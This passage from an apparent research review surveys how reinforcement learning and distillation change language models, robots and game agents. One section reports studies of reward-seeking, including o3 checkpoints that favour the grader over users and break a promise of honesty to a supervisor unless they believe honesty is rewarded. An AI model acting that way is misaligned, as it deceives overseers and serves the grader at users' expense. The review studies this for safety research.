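Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning alone. For the four distilled models, the average was about 8%, or 11% if QwQ is counted as distilled. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. This fits the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, in which distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not.

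The timing and the choice of step both matter. In two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones of the same length made the hybrid perform worse than the base model.

But the hybrid adds more than better timing to the base model. It uses the thinking model at every token, and its steering directions are trained on the thinking model's output, so they might supply something the base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues point out that the hybrids built from purely reinforcement-trained models steer only about 5–12% of tokens, with a handful of directions, which is too little to encode the answers to particular problems. This is a good argument against memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out that a direction contributes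 a general habit the base model never had.

The evidence therefore supports the title's claim well for much of what reinforcement learning added to these models, but not all of it. On MATH500, the two larger hybrids of this kind closed only 50% and 60% of the gap. The remaining gap might be due to new mechanisms or imperfect steering directions. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for the distilled models, where low recovery could mean that the method failed to find directions that exist.

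Hu and colleagues examined a distilled model by another route. They left the base model's feed-forward networks in place and trained a small add-on for each layer, so that

new network's output ≈ old network's output + add-on's output

The add-on consists of features, each representing something that fine-tuning changed. For a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the add-ons typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that distillation had added. A language model then sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the texts that activate them. About 48% looked like features of ordinary language, 37% responded to technical content in maths, science or code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. By this rough measure, much of the apparent training in reasoning may be training in the subject matter.

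Hu and colleagues traced thinking models' words of hesitation, such as "wait", to 2.4% of the add-ons' features. Removing these features cut the length of responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Researchers can't tell from the texts that activate a feature whether the underlying concept is new, because the base model may already have represented it and fine-tuning may only have attached a new response to it.

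### Changing where a model looks

Hu and colleagues' add-ons apply only to the feed-forward networks, and the distilled model's attention parts had little effect when combined with the base model's feed-forward networks. In other cases, most of the change seems to be in attention. Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied a bias instead of an ability in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026). A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option after the user adds "I think the answer is B."

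Gupta and colleagues found that most base models already give in to misleading hints in plain text, before the assistant training that many people blame for this bias. In most of the models they studied, a few attention heads are largely responsible. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant barely changed how often the assistant gave in, so the difference between the two models doesn't lie in those weights. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading hint, was enough to bring out the bias in chat format.

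They then compared successive stages of training in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made the hints more effective. To find out why, they ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage on the same prompts and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers, much as Baherwani and colleagues did with pretraining checkpoints. In both directions, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping the patterns in random sets of six layers, twenty sets per model, moved it less than 30% of the way.

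Those random sets excluded every layer that the researchers had already linked to the bias. In an earlier round, some random sets in one model included a later layer with an important head, and these moved the effect as much as the middle layers did. The change can therefore pass through more than one place. Even so, this is one of the few studies that combine a causal test with controls and look at a single stage of training. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a mechanism from pretraining, but a tendency to give in to hints may be easier to strengthen than an ability that requires many correct steps.

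### Learning to play without new concepts

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in noughts and crosses. The game has 5,478 legal positions, few enough for a program to list them all and calculate the best moves in each. Before training, the models chose a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when the software forced them to answer in the right format. After training, they did so in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and the setup.

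The researchers had seven hypotheses about what the models might represent. Some concern things that are plain from the prompt, such as whose turn it is and how far the game has progressed. Others are more abstract, such as whether the player must block or whether two positions are mirror images. The researchers trained probes for six of these hypotheses on the models' hidden states before and after reinforcement learning, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the middle layer of the best model, probes for the turn, the stage of the game and whether the position was legal scored 1.000 both before and after training. The other three scored between 0.68 and 0.86, and none changed by more than 0.005.

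Adaptation did change how prominent each concept was. Nagar and Tan mapped the hidden states so that similar positions lay close together. They then measured how well each concept separated the positions along the map's main axis. In a middle layer, separation by turn fell to a seventeenth of its original value, while separation by stage of the game rose 8.5 times. Mirror images and strategic situations never organised the map.

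They conclude that training reorganised concepts without adding or removing any. This is convincing for the concepts they tested, but it doesn't cover concepts they didn't think of. They also read the hidden states only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything a model works out while writing its reasoning.

The reorganisation may not be what improved the play. Steering the model along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it is did not change its move. To find where the decision lies, the researchers took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and patched the hidden state from the first position in each pair into the second. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the first position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated position. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Whatever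 turns a position into a move must have improved greatly during training, but none of the probes identified it. A model can therefore gain an ability without gaining any of the concepts on a researcher's list, and the list may omit whatever produced the ability.

### Thirteen features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the clearest claim that reinforcement learning creates something new. It examines 29 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, from training step 2 to step 58. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint provides the same 24,576 features for all of them. Thirteen of these features start with a score near zero and end with a clearly positive one.

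Four of the thirteen have an obvious meaning. One responds to "The final answer is", another to openings such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write" before a new equation, and the fourth to words for taking a step, such as "test" and "using". The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch.

The score does not simply measure whether a feature is active. In simplified form, it is

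score = r·H^α − n

where r is the feature's share of all feature activity on reasoning words, n is its share on other words, and H, between 0 and 1, measures how evenly the feature responds to different kinds of reasoning word (α sets how much that counts). Suppose H is 1 and a feature accounts for 0.2% of activity on both kinds of word. Its score is zero, although it is active throughout. If the shares later become 0.3% and 0.1%, the score turns positive because the feature has become more selective. The paper states that the thirteen features are barely active in the early checkpoints, but the evidence it presents is the rise in their scores.

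The behaviours themselves may also not have been new. Before reinforcement learning, the model already solved 65% of the problems in MATH500, which it could hardly have done without writing equations and giving final answers. Training may have made it do these things more often or with more consistent wording. That could still be an important change, but it is closer to the change in timing that Venhoff and colleagues describe.

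To show that a feature did not exist earlier in another form, researchers would need to look for it in several ways:

- **The starting point.** They would have to include the base model itself, because the second training step comes after the first changes to the weights.
- **The list of features.** An autoencoder trained only on the final checkpoint learns the directions that describe that checkpoint best. The base model might represent the same thing in another direction, or spread it over several features. A crosscoder trained on both models, or the linear translation that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, could reveal a counterpart.
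- **The text.** Every checkpoint should read the same text. A feature for "The final answer is" has little to respond to in a model that rarely writes the phrase.
- **Prompting.** A few worked examples might activate the feature in the base model, much as a function vector brought out GPT-J's knowledge of opposites.
- **A placebo.** Out of 24,576 features, some will rise during any training. A second run, with rewards unrelated to whether the answers are correct, would show how many.

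Even a feature that passed all these tests might have no effect on the model's output. The paper reports no experiment that removes the thirteen features from the trained model or adds them to the base model, so it is unknown whether they help the model solve problems. In a related experiment, training that used the activity of reasoning features as an extra signal raised average scores from 36.7% to 38.4%. This suggests that such features are useful as a group, but provides little evidence about these thirteen.

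Researchers can show reuse by finding one working version of the mechanism in the base model, but to show novelty they have to rule out every form the mechanism could have taken there. Each failed search makes novelty more likely without proving it.

### A single feature for calling tools

The most detailed attempt to isolate an ability learned through reinforcement learning concerns tool use. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software functions in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders on the pair, using equal numbers of web texts and tool-use examples. Thirty-six of the crosscoders had separate groups of features for each model, and twelve were ordinary.

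Shportko and colleagues first replaced a model's hidden states with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Tool correctness, their main measure, rose from 19% to an average of 50% in the trained model, and from 0% to 7% in the base model. The base model's small gain suggests that the shared features carry some of the ability. The trained model's gain is harder to explain, because a faithful reconstruction should not change tool correctness by 31 points. The researchers suspect that the crosscoder discards noise that had interfered with tool use.

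To find the important features, they looked for ones that were active on tool-use text and quiet on ordinary text. They then amplified the best candidates in the trained model by changing its hidden state to

h′ = h + (s − 1)·f·a

where f is the feature's strength, a is its direction in the trained model and s is the amplification. With s = 32, a single feature from the trained model's own group raised tool correctness by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, which is 26 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48 to 82 points. The feature responds to the markers and standard phrases around a tool call.

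The name "tool correctness" overstates what the measure tests, because an answer counts as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt, even one that doesn't suit the request. In Shportko and colleagues' published example, the prompt lists seven functions and contains no clear request. Without amplification, the model outputs a question about what the user wants. With amplification, it generates a made-up user request to split a list into chunks and calls the function for that. Only the second response counts as correct, although many users would prefer the first. Shportko and colleagues say that they measure how readily the model calls tools, and they don't claim that the base model lacked the ability.

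The size of the effect is also uncertain. They tried several amplifications and numbers of features on the same 40 prompts, reported the best result, and did not repeat the test on new prompts, so 65 points is probably too high. The effect still looks real, because a single feature gave at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers they tried.

The divided crosscoder concentrated the ability without isolating it. The table shows the best results in the same layer:

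| Features amplified | Number of features | Gain in tool correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's own group | 1 | 65 points |
| Shared group | 1 | 32.5 points |
| Shared group | 38 | 62.5 points |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 points |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70 points |

With enough features, the shared group did almost as well as the group exclusive to the trained model, and an ordinary crosscoder did at least as well. If the exclusive group had captured everything reinforcement learning added, the shared features should have had little effect. Penalising the exclusive features also pushed some of the information into the shared group. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the exclusive group as a filter that collects the most distinctive part of the change, rather than a sink that collects all of it. Dividing the list lets researchers influence the behaviour through one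 feature when they would otherwise need dozens.

By the standards of Ciaperoni and colleagues, this causal test is incomplete. Amplifying the feature shows that it can trigger a tool call, but the researchers did not remove it to see whether the trained model needs it. They also did not add its direction to the base model, which is possible because the two models have the same architecture. If the base model then began to call tools in the right format, reinforcement learning probably added little more than a trigger. If it didn't, the mechanism that carries out the call might be new as well. As a control, a crosscoder could be trained on the base model and a copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task without tools. This would show how many features look exclusive to one model even when the training doesn't involve tools.

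## How varied environments produce general skills

Comparing a model before and after training can show what changed, but it doesn't explain why training favoured that change over another. Most tasks have several solutions. An agent learning to shop on one website could memorise where the buttons are or learn to read their labels, and either would earn the reward. An agent trained on a thousand websites can earn the reward on all of them by reading labels, whereas each set of memorised positions works on only one.

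According to the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies' main research bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skills. One such skill is making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

### When a general strategy takes over

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how many environments this might take. Suppose an agent divides a fixed number of attempts equally among M environments. In each one, it initially uses a local trick with probability p_L and a general strategy with probability p_G. Both always succeed, and anything else fails. Each environment has a different local trick, but the general strategy is the same in all of them.

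Each update strengthens a successful strategy in proportion to how often the agent uses it. Every environment strengthens the general strategy, while only one strengthens any given trick. The general strategy therefore grows faster if

p_G > p_L / M, or equivalently M > p_L / p_G

If the agent starts by using local tricks in 20% of attempts and the general strategy in 1%, the general strategy grows faster when there are more than 20 environments. Its lead then widens, because each increase in use strengthens it further. With fewer than 20 environments, the agent ends up with a separate habit for each one. Only the variety of environments explains this difference, since the total number of attempts is the same in both cases.

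Real environments are less separate than this. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes skills and motivations as spreading from one domain to similar ones. A thousand shops built from one template would count as little more than one environment, since the same button positions work in all of them.

Whether training strengthens a general strategy also depends on how likely that strategy was at the start. If it never occurs in any attempt, varied environments cannot strengthen it. The behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts an AI's patterns of thought from both their initial likelihood and how training selects among them.

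Developers also can't train on every environment they would like, which *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests is one reason for slow progress in using ordinary software. A thousand agents can't all practise checking out on Amazon, so developers have to build copies of websites and apps, which takes a lot of labour. Training therefore favours programs that are easy to copy and reset, which aren't representative of an open world.

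### One game with many kinds of task

*Lumine* (2025) describes ByteDance's agent of the same name, which plays *Genshin Impact*, a large open-world game with fights, puzzles and a long story. The agent started as a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Five times a second, it receives the screen image and produces the next six steps of keyboard and mouse input. Unlike many agents that rely on a scaffold, it gets no coordinates or other hidden game data.

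Lumine learned by imitating people, in three stages:

| Stage | Training data | What the agent could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 1,731 hours | Handle objects, fight, use menus and find its way around |
| Instructions | 200 hours | Complete over 80% of tasks lasting from 10 seconds to several minutes |
| Reasoning | 15 hours | Complete missions lasting hours |

The last stage used less than 1% of the data but coincided with the largest increase in how long the agent could keep working towards a goal. The agent may have already learned the necessary skills in earlier stages, much as models in Qu's experiments needed fewer examples of combined operations once they knew the individual operations.

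During the first stage, Lumine learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus at a basic level, and finally to navigate and use mechanisms specific to the game. No training targeted any of these abilities individually.

This order has several possible explanations. Players may interact with objects more often than they solve puzzles, in which case the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues would predict that the agent learns interaction first. Interaction might also be easier to learn, or the later skills might depend on it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing many of the interactions from the recordings. If this delayed only interaction, frequency would be the better explanation. If it also delayed navigation, then navigation probably depends on interaction.

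Lumine's later missions differed in how much of their content it had already seen:

| Mission | Approximate length | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mondstadt story, Act I | 1 hour | Yes |
| Mondstadt story, Acts II and III | 4 hours | In the recorded play, but not in the reasoning data |
| First mission in the Liyue region | 1 hour | No |
| *Wuthering Waves*, a different game | 100 minutes | No |
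| *Honkai: Star Rail*, first chapter | 5 hours | No |

Lumine completed all of them, and it finished Act I about as efficiently as expert players. Acts II and III are weak evidence of generality because the agent had imitated people playing them. The two other games are stronger evidence. Fights in *Honkai: Star Rail* are turn-based, so the agent could not simply reuse its timing from the real-time fights in *Genshin Impact*.

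But both games share many conventions with *Genshin Impact*, such as markers that point to the next objective, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same studio. The underlying vision-language model may also have been trained on web text about the games. Lumine's recorded play came from only one game, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of training on more games. To test that, researchers would have to train one agent on a single game and another on many, with the same total hours of play.

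### Robots that learn from human video

Robotics researchers have varied the training data more directly. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked when a robot model can learn from videos of people. Filming people is easier than operating robots, but a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper.

Volunteers or staff did household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and, in some recordings, on each wrist. Software reconstructed their hand movements. Kareer and colleagues treated the person as another robot, so the model learned to predict the path of a hand in the same way as that of a gripper. It also learned to predict a short description of each step. The training objective did not specify which human and robot movements matched. The model learned how far to open the gripper only from robot data,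 because this is hard to estimate from a video of a hand.

They then fine-tuned π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, on equal parts human and robot data. For each task, only the human data covered the situation in the test. The human data amounted to 14 hours across four tasks:

| Task | What only the human data covered | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
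| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53 | 63 |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

The first two scores are success rates, the third reflects how many objects the robot placed correctly, and the last is sorting accuracy. Without the human videos, the robot could pick up eggs but placed them in the cartons at random.

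To find out whether this depended on pretraining, Kareer and colleagues started from several versions of the model. They ranged from one with no robot pretraining to one pretrained on data from many scenes, tasks and types of robot. They fine-tuned each version with and without human data and measured the gain as

gain = score with human and robot data − score with robot data only

The subtraction is needed because more diverse pretraining improved the robot even without human videos. The gain from human videos appeared only after pretraining passed a certain scale, and less thoroughly pretrained versions got little from the same videos, so learning from human video fits the definition of an emergent capability. Kareer and colleagues describe the gain as growing with both the size and the diversity of the pretraining data, so it is hard to know how much diversity alone contributed.

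The robot had never worked in the new homes, but people had recorded the human data there. The result therefore shows transfer from the human body to the robot's. A home that appears in neither the human data nor the robot data would be a harder test.

### Whether shared representations cause the transfer

Kareer and colleagues propose that diverse pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot actions in the same way. They averaged the hidden states at the last layer of the model's vision-language part and plotted them in two dimensions. Without pretraining, human and robot data formed separate groups. With more diverse pretraining, the groups overlapped more, and the gain from human data grew.

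The two trends could have a common cause. Diverse pretraining might teach the model more about objects and goals, which would both help it learn from videos and make its hidden states more alike. The t-SNE map is also a rough measure. It mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so distances between groups can be misleading.

Ideally, the model's representations of people and robots would overlap only partly. The model has to encode that a person and a robot are both picking up an egg, but it also has to encode which body it controls so that it can choose suitable movements. A causal test would therefore target the shared part. Researchers could train a narrowly pretrained model with an added penalty for representing the same action differently in people and robots. If the model then learned more from human video, this would support the explanation. They could also patch the hidden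 state for a human action into the robot's run and check whether the robot attempts the same action.

As a different check, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data in *EgoStudy* fixed at about 350 hours and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. They trained two kinds of model. One adapts a vision-language model to choose actions, as Kareer and colleagues did, and the other starts from a video generator and predicts future images together with actions.

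With 100 times as much human data, the error in predicting where a real two-handed robot's wrist would move fell by about 20% for both the vision-language model and the video model. In a simulated kitchen, it fell by 15% for the vision-language model and 10% for the video model. Predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not improve consistently.

Transfer was therefore selective. If human and robot actions shared a single representation of everything, finger movements should have improved too. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much in how their fingers move, and that errors in tracking fingers on video add to the problem. The shared representation may cover the object and the rough path towards it but not the grasp, which fits Kareer and colleagues' decision to learn gripper control only from robot data.

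*EgoStudy* also found no threshold. On the real robot, wrist error fell each time the researchers added human data. This doesn't contradict Kareer and colleagues, who varied the pretraining rather than the amount of human video. They also scored two tasks as successes or failures, and as the accounts of emergence in language models showed, such scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump.

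After further training in the simulated kitchen, success rates rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. These gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes per 240 attempts, and either gain alone could be due to chance.

In another *EgoStudy* comparison, models whose human data came from one source had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models with a similar amount from several sources. This gap looks implausibly large for an effect of diversity alone, since increasing the data a hundredfold had reduced the error by only a fifth. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot supervision also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

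Detailed captions also led to fewer errors than captions of one verb and one noun. Language may therefore help link human and robot bodies, because the same sentence can describe both doing the same thing.

### Measuring which traits spread

Imitation rewards a model for matching a person's actions, whereas reinforcement learning selects among the model's own. Researchers have begun to borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to describe this selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

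Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the factor by which training changes that attempt's weight, and a bar means an average. The first part, selection, increases traits that go along with high reward. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself from one generation to the next.

Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of attempts. It succeeds in 60% of attempts with checking and 40% of attempts without, and one update doubles the weight of every success. The average w is 1.6 with checking and 1.4 without, which gives an overall average w̄ of 1.42. With no transmission effect, checking rises from 10% to 0.16/1.42, or about 11.3%.

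The trait does not have to cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this with a small artificial policy in which a hidden quality of each action determined the reward. A second trait did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality. It became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. When no action showed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

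Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for the same problem. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several models and training setups.

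A model can succeed in many environments by working out what the grader (the program or model that scores the attempts) will reward, and then doing that. *Physics of RL* studies this strategy, called reward-seeking, in a toy model. More diverse training can offset a low initial chance of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The condition M > p_L/p_G gives such a line, since a general strategy that is ten times rarer at the start needs ten times as many environments.

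### A general skill that nobody wanted

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader usually behaves like one trying to help its user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

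The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and measured how much their behaviour differed. They put the information in training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt might recognise that it is being tested.

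Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, their effect changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints absorbed documents better.

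In another test, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards completing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so 87% is close to its normal rate. The rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so its good conduct depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discuss honesty so much, but their effects differed little.

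Højmark and colleagues argue that this tendency grows because tracking the grader scores well in many environments, which is the same mechanism as in the shopping example. Their evidence for it is only indirect, because they compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run and so measured the effect of more training rather than more varied training. A direct test would use equal compute to train one copy of a model on, say, 10 environments and another on 1,000, and then apply their measurement to both.

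The effect is not universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too few kinds of environment, for reward-seeking to develop. We can't tell without experiments that vary these two factors separately.

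### Generality and overlap

Training in varied environments removes only the shortcuts that fail in at least one of them. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The game generated many different levels, but the coin was at the far right in all of them. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned a strategy that worked in every training level, so thousands more levels of the same kind would not have corrected it.

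Reward-seeking is an extreme case because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will do well in every environment that has a grader, including any that developers add to expose the habit. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that broader training alone can remove it. Adding environments can even favour reward-seeking if the new environments make other strategies less reliable.

A high score in an unfamiliar environment can have two explanations. The agent may have a skill that doesn't depend on the details of its training, or the new environment may share the features of training that the agent relies on. The number of new environments matters less than whether they break correlations that held throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and observed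 what the agents pursued in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. Salient features turned out to be important, which suggests that an agent's behaviour in a new environment depends partly on what was easiest to notice during training.

One could test Lumine by hiding the objective markers in *Wuthering Waves* while leaving the written instructions in place. If Lumine understands the mission, it should still make progress by reading the instructions and exploring, though more slowly, but if it has instead learned to follow markers, it would wander. It would do so even though it had completed the same mission in this unfamiliar game when the markers were visible.

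## How agents represent the world and choose actions

An agent can rely on local rules that work in some situations, such as following the markers on a screen, or on a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the environment's state and how that state changes. To find out which an agent uses, researchers look for world models in hidden states, and the best-known attempt used a board game.

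### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The model still predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

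In 2023, Li and colleagues found that probes could read the board from the model's hidden states. Linear probes failed at first because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore switches category every turn. When other researchers trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes were almost perfect.

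The researchers also tested whether the model uses this board. They altered the model's hidden states until the probe read a different position, such as one with a disc's colour reversed, and then let the computation continue. The model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is much stronger evidence that it uses the board than the probe's results alone.

The result doesn't depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

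### Rules that add up to a board

The main objection is that OthelloGPT may compute its board with many local rules. Researchers who analyzed the network found one such rule in a single neuron. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does nothing for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

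The design of a transformer makes it likely that OthelloGPT uses something like rules that are usually right. A person would update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and a layer can't use the board it computed for one move to compute the board for the next. The model therefore has to work out most of the position in parallel, and such rules are one way to do so.

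A collection of rules and a world model are therefore compatible, since the rules can produce a board that the model then uses. What matters is whether that board stays correct in unfamiliar games. If two histories h and h′ lead to the same position with the same player to move, a model that relies only on the position should satisfy

P(next move | h) = P(next move | h′)

The Othello openings F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3 lead to the same board. A model that accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after the other is responding to the order of the moves.

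*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes this kind of test, run by Vafa and colleagues. The model trained on random games treated identical boards alike, but one trained on championship games did not. The championship model produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Championship players repeat good openings, so a model can probably predict their moves from familiar sequences. Random games contain fewer such shortcuts, which fits the idea that varied training favours general solutions.

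Even the model trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that this probability rises during a game to 7.1% at move 58. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs or was played out of turn. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these signals affect the model's predictions.

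To choose a good move, a player has to anticipate what follows as well as represent the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela, the strongest neural chess engine at the time, internally represents the best future moves, and that its choice depends on them in some positions. General-purpose language models often choose badly, so researchers can ask whether the models represent the situation incorrectly or represent it correctly but still choose badly.

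### Ranking actions correctly and choosing another

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this question using three language models as agents in two environments. The models were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

One environment was a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, where the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal. It saw only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything the agent had seen so far, so the model didn't have to remember the map. The two larger models succeeded on 55–58% of maps and the smallest on 13%. In many runs, the agent went back and forth between the same cells.

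The other environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent gets a request, such as one for a media player under a certain price, and has 15 steps to search, click and buy. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the purchase matches the request.

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the models represent action value, meaning how good the future is likely to be after each available action. In the grid, they defined the value of action a in state s as

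V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s_a is the cell that the action leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. Suppose the agent is at (1,1), the goal is at (1,4), and the agent has just found an obstacle at (1,2):

| Move | New cell | Distance ignoring obstacles | Shortest known route | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (1,2) | 2 | blocked | – |
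| Right | (2,1) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Left | (0,1) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Down | (1,0) | 4 | 6 | −6 |

Distance alone favours walking into the obstacle, and it rates going down as highly as going sideways. The values take the detour into account.

Nobody can calculate the value of a click in the shop that exactly, so Luo and colleagues estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each candidate product and averaging the final rewards.

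Linear probes were trained to predict the best action from hidden states recorded before the model wrote anything. In the grid, the probe ranked the actions correctly while the agent chose wrongly in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. When an agent chose wrongly, the probe was right more than 95% of the time. In the shop, the agents picked the better product only about half the time. The probe alone was right in 40–44% of cases, and the agent alone in 8–13%.

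Losing track of the map doesn't explain the agent's bad choices in the grid. Another probe recovered the status of over 96% of cells, and the probe for action value also worked where the agent had to go around a known obstacle.

However, a probe learns from thousands of correct answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines. If a hidden state encodes the map and the goal, which are both in the prompt, a probe could rank the moves even if the model has never evaluated them. Luo and colleagues' result shows that the information needed for a better choice is easy to extract. It is less certain that the model has already evaluated the moves, and interventions can test this better than probes can.

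### Why the probe's direction did little

Luo and colleagues steered the models along the probe's own direction, so that the probe would read a higher value for the better action. This barely changed what the models preferred. Larger changes in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, x and y, which both rise as going right becomes more valuable. A probe can predict that value from x alone. If later layers use only y to choose the action, adding to x changes the probe's prediction but not the action.

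To find a more useful direction, Luo and colleagues measured how hidden states change when values change naturally. In the grid, they used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in the first and an obstacle in the second. For each pair, they recorded the difference in hidden states, Δh, and in decoded values, Δv. They then fitted a map B that makes this quantity small:

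Σ |Δh − B·Δv|² + λ|B|²

The second term, with its constant λ, discourages large entries in B. Multiplying B by a desired change in value gives the edit, called Natural Value Transport. In the example, x and y both change whenever the value does, so the edit changes both.

This edit shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits with the learned relationship scrambled showed the same pattern, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

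But the edit may change more than value, because adding an obstacle to a prompt also changes how the model represents that cell. A representation of "blocked above" could affect the choice without the model evaluating the alternatives. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may differ in more than value.

They then combined the two tools in a controller. At each step, the probe picked the best action and the learned edit pushed the model towards it:

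| Model | Grid success | Average shop reward |
|---|---|---|
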